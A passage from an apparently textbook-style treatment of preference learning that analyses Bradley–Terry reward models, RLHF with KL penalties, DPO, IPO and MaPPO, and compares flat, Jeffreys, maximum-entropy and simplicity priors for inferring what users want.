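Most people can pick the better of two answers from a language model, but few can write the answer they want. Such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Here the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a complete answer $y$, and the language model is a policy because it gives every possible answer a probability.

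### How a comparison becomes a likelihood

The usual model of these choices goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each answer has a reward $r(x,y)$. If two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. This is the noisily rational person again, with two options and a rationality of 1. If the answers are equally good, the person picks either with probability 0.5. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives it 0.95.

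A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Write $y_w$ for the answer that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

If the comparisons are independent, the loss used in ordinary reward-model training is the negative log-likelihood, so training computes an MLE. For a single pair of answers, if one wins $k$ of $n$ comparisons, the estimated reward gap is $\log(k/(n-k))$. Eight wins out of ten give a gap of $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

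Comparisons between answers to a prompt determine only the differences between the answers' rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer leaves the probability of preferring one answer to another unchanged. Guarantees about the MLE therefore usually require an additional constraint on the rewards, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

### From a reward to a policy and back

The standard next step trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training. It maximises

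$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. In this literature and the rest of this section, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, not the person's rationality.

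Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$, where

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the best policy is $\pi_r$ itself. Suppose the reference policy writes a short summary 20% of the time and a long one 80% of the time, and the short one has a reward 1 higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of a short summary rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its probability becomes 0.65. With $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes 0.9998.

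Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses this formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we put this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss for a policy is then

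$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

The reference policy serves as a baseline inside the logistic function. If the reference policy gives the winner four times the loser's probability, a trained policy with the same ratio has an implicit reward gap of zero. The implicit reward is higher for the winner only when the trained policy's ratio is above four.

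This replacement of rewards with policies is exact when the policy is a table with a free probability for every answer to every prompt, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) derives it for that case. A real network cannot represent every such table, so the person's true reward may not match any policy the network can represent. The MLE is then only the best fit among the policies that it can represent.

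### Is the reference policy a prior?

Two papers from 2025 differ on whether DPO is a maximum likelihood or a MAP estimate. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it maximum likelihood in *MaPPO* and offer their own method as the MAP alternative. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) call DPO itself a MAP estimate in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, with a prior centred on the reference policy. The prior's log-density is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant.

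The DPO loss has no term for a prior. It sums the logs of Bradley–Terry probabilities, one for each comparison. With no comparisons, the sum is zero for every policy, so the loss doesn't favour any policy, whereas a MAP estimate under Ye and colleagues' prior would be the reference policy. A DPO run with no data would also return the reference policy, but only because training starts there.

A prior over policies has less influence as evidence accumulates, as the Dirichlet prior did after 200 archived newsletters, but the reference policy in DPO keeps its influence however much data there is. For the person who prefers short summaries with a reward gap of 1, and with $\beta = 0.5$, DPO gives short summaries a probability of 0.65 after a million comparisons if the reference policy gave them 0.2, and 0.88 if it gave them 0.5. This happens because the reference policy is part of how DPO converts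 a reward into a policy, and more evidence about the reward doesn't change that conversion.

So Lan and colleagues are right about standard DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also present the loss as a log-likelihood, and the survey adds that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues, whom Ye and colleagues cite for the Bayesian interpretation, call their objective maximum likelihood too.

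Ye and colleagues' description does fit their own loss, though not exactly. They train a strong language model on the successes and failures of a weaker one, and add $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the standard DPO loss. The reference policy is therefore both the baseline in the likelihood and the centre of the prior. But their loss averages over the $N$ comparisons, while a log-posterior adds them up. The loss therefore corresponds to a prior whose log-density is $-N\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which becomes stronger with every comparison in the data set.

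*PIPA* (2025) uses "prior" in yet another sense. It labels answers as positive or negative and shows that DPO is equivalent to an estimation problem in which the distribution of negative answers must equal a fixed prior, the reference model. This prior is an assumption about which answers are typical among the negative ones, and it doesn't assign any policy a probability of being the one the person intended.

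### A prior over answers

The reference policy can correctly be called a prior, but for a different question, namely how probable each text is as a good answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for $\pi_r$ has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior over texts, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $Z$ is the normalising constant. The resulting posterior over texts depends on a reward that the calculation takes as known.

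The two readings are compatible because they describe different steps. Reward-model training estimates what the person wants, expressed as a reward, by maximum likelihood. KL-penalised training then uses that reward to determine which texts to produce, and its solution is a posterior over texts. DPO combines the two steps by finding the reward that best explains the comparisons and representing it by the posterior over texts that the reward would produce. Calling DPO a MAP estimate of the intended policy confuses this posterior over texts with the estimate of what the person wants, which is still maximum likelihood.

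The trained model also differs from a MAP estimate because it samples from the whole posterior over texts, while a MAP estimate would be the single most probable text. Korbak and colleagues note that in translation and similar tasks the most probable output is often poor, and that methods which use the whole distribution do better. Without the KL penalty, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly reflects what people like.

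It is less certain how closely real training follows this result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. The paper's view is that the formal result doesn't cover early stopping, but that early stopping has a similar effect.

Making this prior flat shows what it contributes. A bonus for entropy, or randomness, is the same as a KL penalty towards a policy that gives all answers equal probability. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared the two priors on summaries of online posts, using Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate at which KL-penalised training works well, every model with the entropy bonus soon overoptimised, meaning that it exploited the reward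 model's errors. Lower rates helped the smallest model, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point at either of the lower rates they tried. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. The general result makes sense, though, because almost all strings of words are useless as summaries, and a flat prior gives them the same probability as the useful ones.

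### When one answer always wins

If one answer wins all $n$ comparisons, the formula for the gap gives $\log(n/0)$, which is infinite. The likelihood, $\sigma(g)^n$ for a gap $g$, keeps rising towards 1 as $g$ grows, just as the likelihood kept rising with the score for "archive" after two archived newsletters.

This is the normal case for language models, because a typical data set contains each pair of answers only once, with a score of 1–0. Raters are much less certain than that score implies. Korbak and colleagues cite a summarisation study in which two annotators agreed 68% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, raters who each chose the better answer with probability 0.8 would agree this often, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The true reward gap would then be about 1.39.

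*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that when preferences are one-sided, DPO's implicit reward gap between the winning and losing answers tends to infinity whatever the value of $\beta$. An infinite gap means the losing answer has zero probability, so $\beta$ fails to keep the policy near the reference as it should. In real networks the gap stays finite because answers share parameters and training ends, but these limits don't depend on how sure the person was.

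A prior over the reward gap $g$ gives a finite estimate. With a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the MAP estimate maximises $k\log\sigma(g) + (n-k)\log\sigma(-g) - g^2/2$.

| Wins–losses | Gap, MLE | Gap, MAP estimate | Preference probability at the MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10–0 | infinite | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 100–0 | infinite | 3.36 | 0.97 |
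| 8–2 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The prior that Ye and colleagues use can fail to do this, because the KL divergence stays finite when a policy drops an answer. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers a probability of one half each, and one of them wins the only comparison. A policy that never gives the loser has a divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69, from the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.07, while dropping the loser raises the log-likelihood by 0.69. No policy between these two scores higher, so the MAP estimate drops the loser too, and the implicit gap is still infinite. With $\beta = 1$, the loser keeps a probability of about 0.22. To guarantee a finite gap, the log-prior has to fall without limit as the gap grows, as the Gaussian's does.

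Another remedy changes the loss. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) minimises

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) explains that the IPO loss is smallest when the difference between the log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$, and rises again if the answers move further apart. The paper uses IPO because its own preferences are one-sided. For $\beta = 0.1$ the target difference is 5, which corresponds to an implicit reward gap of 0.5, close to the 0.40 that the Gaussian prior gives after one comparison. But a difference of 5 still multiplies the winner's odds by 148, so a bound on the reward gap doesn't prevent a large change in the policy if $\beta$ is small.

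### MaPPO's loss

Lan and colleagues focus on pairs of answers that are nearly tied. In one of their examples, the question is how long a printer needs for 200 pages at 17 pages per minute. Both answers reach 12 minutes by the same method, and an external reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. DPO does not use these scores, and it widens the gap between the answers' probabilities as if one answer were wrong. Because its loss depends only on the difference between the two, it can also lower the probability of both, as long as that of the rejected answer falls further.

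Maximum a Posteriori Preference Optimization (MaPPO) multiplies the losing answer's term by the gap between the external scores, $\Delta_r$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \Delta_r\, \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

If $\Delta_r = 1$, this is the DPO loss. For the printer question $\Delta_r$ is 0.04, so the direct pressure on the losing answer almost disappears while the pressure to raise the winner remains. Lan and colleagues report these log-probabilities for their example before and after training:

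| | Before preference training | DPO | MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning answer | −14.3 | −121.5 | −10.4 |
| Losing answer | −43.4 | −443.2 | −321.1 |
| Difference | 29.1 | 321.7 | 310.7 |

DPO made the correct, preferred answer far less probable than it had been, while MaPPO made it slightly more probable. But the gap between the preferred and losing answers is nearly as large under MaPPO as under DPO. Lan and colleagues argue that their factor keeps the ratio bounded, but for any $\Delta_r$ above zero the loss keeps falling as the losing answer's probability approaches zero, so MaPPO weakens the push towards an infinite gap without removing it.

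A broader check measured log-probabilities per token on held-out pairs. Among pairs with a score gap of at most 0.1, both answers became less probable in 75.9% after DPO and in 22.6% after MaPPO. The two methods differed much less on pairs with larger gaps, as we would expect from the loss.

### Is MaPPO's prior a prior?

To derive the loss, Lan and colleagues multiply the Bradley–Terry likelihood by a function they call the prior probability of the learned reward. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the learned rewards of the two answers, it is

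$$p(r) = \frac{\exp(r_w) + \exp(r_l)}{\exp(r_w) + \exp(\Delta_r\, r_l)}$$

The numerator cancels the denominator of the likelihood, leaving $\sigma(r_w - \Delta_r r_l)$. The algebra is correct, but the function is not a prior in the sense of Bayes' rule.

A prior must be fixed before the learner sees the history, but this one uses the labels "winner" and "loser", which come from the history. If the comparison had gone the other way, the same two rewards would have had a different prior probability. The function is also not a probability or a normalised density. With $\Delta_r = 0.04$, learned rewards of 0 for the winner and 1 for the loser give a value of about 1.8, although Lan and colleagues say that the function lies between 0 and 1. The value grows without limit as the loser's reward rises. When $\Delta_r = 1$, the function equals 1 for every reward, so its total over all rewards is infinite.

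The dependence on the outcome is a more serious problem than the missing normalisation. Statisticians often use priors that don't integrate to 1, and Syed and Schapire's penalised likelihood also omits its constant. But depending on the outcome makes $p(r)$ part of the evidence. In the experiments, the external reward model also supplied the preference labels. It scored eight answers to each prompt, and the best became the winner and the worst the loser. The factor $\Delta_r$ therefore restores information about how close the scores were, which was lost when they were converted to labels. This information about the comparison is useful, but it isn't a belief held beforehand.

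Lan and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that experts normally construct priors and that this form keeps the loss simple. They also prove that many changes to the form are equivalent to changing the reward model. These arguments are about which function to choose. They would apply equally if $\Delta_r$ were called a weight in the loss, which is more accurate.

### What MaPPO's results support

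The weight does improve scores. Before any preference training, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model, scored 15.35 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 13.1 on Arena-Hard. DPO raised these scores to 18.24 and 14.2, and DPO with MaPPO raised them to 30.56 and 18.4. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether the model's answer beats one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote itself, with a correction for length. Arena-Hard works in much the same way, with 500 technical problems and reference answers from an earlier GPT-4. MaPPO improved on DPO on both benchmarks for all seven models tested, although a version that repeatedly gathers new answers fell slightly on Arena-Hard for one of them, from 36.6 to 35.8.

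RPO, which also uses the size of the score gap but in a different way, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 0.75 points, while MaPPO raised it by 6.23. So how the loss uses the scores seems to matter. These results aren't evidence for MAP estimation over maximum likelihood, because neither method has a prior over rewards or policies.

The benchmarks are also weak evidence about anyone's intended policy. A reward model chose the winning answers in training, and GPT-4 Turbo chose them in the test. A higher score shows that GPT-4 Turbo favors the trained model's answers more, averaged over questions whose writers never state what they wanted. Lan and colleagues also had people compare 1,000 pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with five raters judging each pair. The majority preferred MaPPO's answer to DPO's in 59.4% of cases, give or take 3 points. This is better evidence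 that the answers are good, but the raters judged overall quality, such as correctness and clarity, and not whether an answer was what the person who wrote the prompt had in mind.

Pooling comparisons from many people causes a further problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that the Bradley–Terry model does not solve the problem of combining different people's preferences. Suppose 60% of users always prefer long summaries and 40% always prefer short ones. The pooled data look like the choices of one hesitant person, with a reward gap between long and short summaries of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that is evenly split, the trained model writes long summaries 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer short summaries therefore nearly always get long ones, even though the model fits the pooled comparisons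 as well as any policy could.

### Other users as the prior

To serve an individual, the learner needs an estimate for that individual, and one person may supply only a handful of comparisons. Here a real prior is available, because other users have already made theirs. Let each answer have a list of features $f(x,y)$, such as brevity and plain wording, and let user $u$'s reward be the weighted sum $w_u \cdot f(x,y)$. From earlier users the learner fits the average weights $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much people differ and which tastes go together. If the weights are roughly Gaussian across the population, the MAP estimate for a new user is

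$$\hat w_u = \arg\max_w \left[\sum_i \log \sigma\big(w \cdot (f_{w,i} - f_{l,i})\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (w-\mu)\right]$$

where $f_{w,i}$ and $f_{l,i}$ are the features of the winning and losing answers. Both terms now have their proper roles. The first contains only this user's comparisons, and the second was complete before the user arrived.

In one example population, the weights for brevity and plain wording each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A new user picks the briefer of two summaries that differ only by one unit of brevity. The MLE for brevity is infinite, and the data do not determine the MLE for plain wording. The MAP estimate is 0.40 for brevity, as in the table of one-sided wins, and 0.6 times that, or 0.24, for plain wording. After ten such choices the estimates are 1.63 and 0.98. They imply a 73% chance that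 the user will choose the plainer of two equally long summaries that differ by one unit of plain wording, although the data include no such choice by this user. A Dirichlet prior that treats each situation separately cannot use the choices about brevity to predict this one.

The prior is less helpful to a user with unusual tastes. Suppose people on average give length a weight of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new user picks the shorter summary every time. The MAP estimate falls to zero after eight choices and favours short summaries only after the ninth. With a standard deviation of 1, it falls to zero after two choices and favours short summaries after the third. The learner therefore needs a good estimate of the population's spread as well as its average, because if it underestimates the spread, it will be slow to learn that a user's tastes are unusual.

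The Gaussian shape can also be wrong. In the population that splits 60 to 40 over long and short summaries, the average weight describes almost nobody, so a prior with two peaks fits better. If users pick their preferred length 80% of the time, a single choice of a short summary raises the probability that the user belongs to the minority from 0.4 to 0.73, which changes the MAP estimate.

Who the earlier users were also matters. Korbak and colleagues point out that most studies recruited their raters only from the United States, or only from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that raters' tastes may not match the general public's. A prior fitted to those raters would be a wrong starting point for everyone else, much as a learner that relied on the dog trainers' habits would have misread other people's silence.

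A small $\beta$ can produce an extreme policy even when the prior keeps the reward estimate modest. After one comparison, the MAP estimate for brevity was 0.40, which means the user would choose the briefer summary about 60% of the time. If the learner puts that reward into the formula for $\pi_r$ with $\beta = 0.1$ and an evenly split reference policy, the odds of the briefer summary rise by a factor of about 55, and the model writes it 98% of the time.

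## What a uniform prior is uniform over

People often say that maximum likelihood "assumes a uniform prior". The argument has three steps:

1. The MAP estimate is the policy with the largest product of likelihood and prior.
2. If the prior is the same for every policy, this is the policy with the largest likelihood.
3. So anyone who uses the MLE is assuming a uniform prior.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct, but step 3 doesn't follow from them, because two methods can give the same estimate under different assumptions. The email assistant's MAP estimate matched the MLE after two deletions, even though the assistant's prior was far from uniform.

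### Maximum likelihood without a prior

R. A. Fisher, the statistician who introduced maximum likelihood, came to reject the claim. According to *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?* (Edwards, 1997), Fisher published the method in 1912 but did not name it until 1922, when he also admitted that his first argument for it had rested on inverse probability, the old term for reasoning from data to the probability of their causes. In *Inverse Probability* (1930), Fisher wrote that the method has "no logical connection with inverse probability at all". He justified it by how well its estimates perform in repeated samples.

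If a user archives 70% of newsletters, the share archived in a record of 100 will be within 9 percentage points of 70% about 95% of the time, whatever anyone believed beforehand. But this describes how the method performs over many records, and doesn't give the probability that a particular policy is the intended one given a single record.

Calling the MLE the most probable policy is a claim about the posterior, which requires a prior. How flat the prior has to be depends on the candidates. With two policies and a user who is right 90% of the time, each deletion multiplies the odds of "delete" by nine. The policy that fits an uneven record better is therefore always more probable if the other started out less than nine times as probable, so even a prior of 0.85 for "archive" would be flat enough.

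If the candidates are all the shares $p$ from 0 to 1, the MLE can be any fraction $K/N$. The log-likelihood has zero slope at the MLE, so the posterior can peak there only if the log-prior also has zero slope there. A smooth prior with zero slope at every fraction is flat. So someone who holds that the MLE is always the most probable value of $p$ must have a prior that is flat in $p$. The same prior may not be flat when we describe the policies in another way.

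### One belief with two peaks

Suppose a user archives a fixed share $p$ of newsletters, deletes the rest and never slips. A learner starts with a uniform prior over $p$ and sees the user archive three newsletters out of four. The likelihood is $p^3(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.75$. Because the prior density is constant, the posterior density peaks there too, so the MAP estimate is 0.75.

We could equally well describe each policy by its log-odds, $\eta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when $p$ is one half and has no upper or lower limit. A neural network that scores two actions also represents a policy this way, since the difference between the two scores is the log-odds.

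To express the same belief in log-odds, the learner has to convert the density. A density is probability per unit of length, and the two scales measure length differently. The step from $p = 0.66$ to 0.67 covers about 0.045 units of log-odds, while the step from 0.98 to 0.99 covers about 0.70. Both steps have a prior probability of 0.01, but on the log-odds scale the second spreads it over a range 16 times as wide. The conversion therefore needs a change-of-variables factor:

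$$P(\eta) = P(p)\left|\frac{dp}{d\eta}\right| = P(p)\, p(1-p)$$

The posterior density in log-odds is then proportional to $p^3(1-p) \times p(1-p)$, or $p^4(1-p)^2$. This is largest at $p = 4/6$, so the MAP estimate is now about 0.67, although the learner's belief and the data are the same as before.

The MLE is the same policy in both parameterizations. *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (2014) explains that the factor applies to the prior but not to the likelihood. The likelihood is the probability of the four observed choices, which is the same number whether we call the policy "$p = 0.75$" or "$\eta = 1.10$".

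| Estimate after 3 of 4, belief uniform in $p$ | Found using $p$ | Found using log-odds, converted to $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| MAP estimate | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Posterior mean | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Posterior median | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The posterior mean moves as well, but the median doesn't, because half of the probability lies on each side of it on either scale. Fisher illustrated this with men running 100 yards. Their speeds and times have differently shaped distributions, so the most common time may not correspond to the most common speed, but the median runner is the same in both.

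Changing the scale here affects the MAP estimate just as adding two imaginary newsletters would, one archived and one deleted, so the effect shrinks as data accumulate. With little data, though, a suitable scale can put the peak almost anywhere. For example, a scale that squeezes the values around 0.2 into a very short interval gives them a very high density.

If the learner instead starts with a prior that is uniform in log-odds and finds the posterior's peak in log-odds, it gets 0.75 again. Fisher saw this as two arbitrary choices cancelling out. Both the flat prior and the location of the peak depend on the description, but using the same description for both removes the dependence. The MAP estimate under a flat prior therefore always equals the MLE, even though people who use different descriptions mean different beliefs by "flat".

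### What a finite list solves

A finite list of policies avoids the problem because each policy has a probability rather than a density. If the only candidates are shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with equal priors, and the person archives three newsletters out of four, the posteriors are about 0.07, 0.35 and 0.59. Writing the candidates as log-odds of −1.10, 0 and 1.10 only changes their labels, so the third candidate is still the MAP estimate.

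For this reason, *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) argues that the problem goes away in a given application if we divide the continuous range into meaningful cells. But the choice of cells can bring the problem back. If we divide the range of $p$ into ten equal cells, the cell from 0.7 to 0.8 has the highest posterior probability, at 0.21. With cells half a unit of log-odds wide, starting from zero, the most probable cell runs from 0.62 to 0.73, at 0.22, and the cell containing 0.75 has only 0.18. Dividing the range helps if the task determines the cells, for instance if the assistant can only be set to whole tenths.

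### Uniform over goals or uniform over policies

Relabelling the options in a finite list doesn't change the probabilities a uniform prior gives them, but splitting or merging options can. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) repeats an example from the philosopher and statistician Glenn Shafer. Equal weights give life around Sirius a probability of 1/2 if the options are "life" and "no life", but 1/3 if they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets". Kass and Wasserman describe this as the finite version of the problem with continuous scales.

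The same thing happens when a learner puts its prior on goals, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but wants an estimate of the policy. A policy's prior probability is then the sum of the prior probabilities of the goals that lead to it. Suppose the kitchen, the printer and the meeting room are to the left of a colleague's desk, and the exit is to the right. A uniform prior over the four goals gives "go left" a probability of 3/4, while a uniform prior over the two first moves gives it 1/2.

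Now the colleague picks up an umbrella, which is twice as probable if they are heading for the exit as if they are heading for any other goal. With equal priors on the goals, the posterior is 0.4 for the exit, which is on the right, and 0.2 for each of the three goals on the left. The exit is the most probable goal, but the most probable first move is left, with a probability of 0.6. A learner that picks the most probable goal and plans a route to it will therefore predict the less probable move.

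| | Equal priors on goals | Equal priors on first moves |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" before the umbrella | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "Left" after the umbrella | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Most probable first move | Left | Right |

Maximum likelihood favours the exit among the goals and "right" among the moves. It can compare the moves without a prior only because the three goals on the left have the same likelihood. If their likelihoods differed, the likelihood of "left" would depend on how probable each goal was. Fisher compared the likelihood of "A or B" to the height of "Jackson or Johnson", which nobody can state without knowing which man is meant. So when several goals lead to the same policy, even the MLE of the policy may require a prior over those goals.

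The gap between the two kinds of uniformity grows with the size of the task. Suppose a user gets newsletters from 100 senders and wants each sender's newsletters either archived or deleted. A uniform prior over all $2^{100}$ policies gives a probability of about 96% to the user wanting newsletters from between 40 and 60 senders archived. Like the Dirichlet priors, it also treats each situation separately, so a learner that had seen the user archive newsletters from 99 senders would still give the last sender a probability of one half. A uniform prior over goals can have the opposite fault, because it gives zero probability to any policy that serves none of the listed goals, as in Loftin and colleagues' grid world.

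Kass and Wasserman think that splitting and merging rarely cause serious trouble in practice, since scientific judgement usually suggests a meaningful level of detail. They add that in a decision problem, the decision may determine the level. A robot that has to open the left or the right door for the colleague needs the probability of each first move, while one that has to fetch a mug or some paper needs the probability of each goal. Knowing the relevant level doesn't determine the prior, though. The robot at the door may still have better reasons to weight the four goals equally than the two directions, and it can then average over the goals when it chooses which door to open.

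### Jeffreys priors

Several statisticians have looked for a rule that would produce the same prior from any description. The best known is due to the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, who published it as *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946). It sets the prior density to

$$P(\theta) \propto \sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$$

where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data can distinguish $\theta$ from nearby values. For a single quantity, it is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood. When a learner watches a fixed number of newsletters, the rule gives a density proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Applying the rule to log-odds gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is what we get by converting the first density with the factor $p(1-p)$. So both descriptions lead to the same belief.

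The rule makes the prior independent of the description, but the MAP estimate still depends on it. The table shows the estimates when three out of four newsletters were archived.

| Prior | MAP estimate using $p$ | MAP estimate using log-odds | MLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in $p$ | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Jeffreys | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Flat in log-odds | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* (2010) divides the posterior density by $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$ before maximizing it, so that the MAP estimate doesn't change with the scale. With a prior uniform in $p$, this gives 0.70 on either scale. With a Jeffreys prior, the division cancels the prior and leaves the MLE. *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* reports the same result for the variance of a Gaussian. An invariant MAP estimate under an invariant prior may therefore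 just be the maximum likelihood estimate.

The main objection to the Jeffreys prior is that it depends on how the learner plans to collect the data, because the Fisher information is an average over all the data that might have come up under that plan. Suppose the learner had planned to watch until the first deletion, which came at the fourth newsletter. The record is still three archived and one deleted, but the prior is now proportional to $1/\big((1-p)\sqrt{p}\big)$. The posterior mean of $p$ rises from 0.70 to 0.78, even though the user may not have known that the learner had a plan. Kass and Wasserman also show that if a learner collects data in two stages under different plans and sets the Jeffreys prior from the first stage's plan, the final posterior depends on which stage came first.

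The rule has a further oddity when applied to policies. Suppose turning left at a junction leads to a corridor with another choice, and turning right ends the task. The learner observes the second choice only when the person turns left, so the Fisher information is greater for policies that turn left often. The rule therefore gives the probability $p$ of turning left a prior density proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-p}$, which has a mean of 2/3, so the learner would start out expecting people to turn left merely because it could learn more from them if they did.

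Jeffreys did not always follow the general rule himself. When he applied it to several unknown means with a common variance, it implied that 30 observations leave no more uncertainty about each mean with ten means to estimate than with one. He considered this unacceptable and changed the rule for such cases. A policy also consists of many unknown quantities, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the general rule to it.

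### Maximum entropy

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) required that two people with the same prior information assign the same prior probabilities. To meet this requirement, he chose the prior by maximum entropy, the principle Ziebart and colleagues later used for paths. For a finite list of candidates, this means maximising $-\sum_i P_i \log P_i$ among the priors that fit the information. If the learner knows only the list, the resulting prior is uniform. If the learner also knows an average, the prior is an exponential curve that matches it.

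Suppose the candidate policies are to delete none, half or all of the newsletters, and earlier users wanted 30% deleted on average. The maximum-entropy prior with that average assigns the three policies probabilities of about 0.55, 0.29 and 0.15. This prior uses the known average without assuming anything else about the earlier users.

However, the result depends on the list, as it does for a uniform prior. If we add policies that delete a quarter and three quarters, the probability of "delete none" falls from 0.55 to 0.40, although we have learned nothing new about what users want. Jaynes acknowledged a related problem for continuous quantities, where the result changes with how the quantity is described. He proposed finding changes that leave the problem essentially the same, such as a change of units, and requiring the prior to stay the same under them. This determines the prior in some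 problems, but many decisions about people's wishes have no obvious changes of this kind. In those cases, the designer must choose a base density to measure entropy against, which Kass and Wasserman consider almost as hard as choosing a prior.

Kass and Wasserman also describe a conflict between maximum entropy and Bayes' rule that Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out. If all we know about a die is that its average roll is 3.5, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we then learn that a roll came up odd, Bayes' rule gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. But if we maximise entropy again, with "odd" as a second constraint alongside the average of 3.5, the probabilities are about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47. A learner can avoid this conflict by using maximum entropy only to set the prior, and Bayes' rule from then on.

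### Simplicity

Another approach gives simpler policies a higher prior, as in the 2019 work on logical program policies. A common way to do this is to encode each policy in bits and set its prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L is the length of the encoding, so each extra bit halves the prior. Because the log-prior falls linearly with $L$, the MAP estimate is the policy with the smallest sum of $L$ and the number of bits needed to record the person's actions given that policy.

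Jorma Rissanen proposed a version for whole numbers in 1983. He looked for the code that would be most efficient in the worst case, without knowing which numbers would come up, and turned its code lengths into a prior. If the number is how many separate rules a user's policy contains, the prior probability is about 0.35 for one rule, 0.17 for two, 0.07 for three and 0.04 for four. Kass and Wasserman object that it isn't clear why a code length should become a probability. A code can store policies efficiently even if short policies aren't the ones people want.

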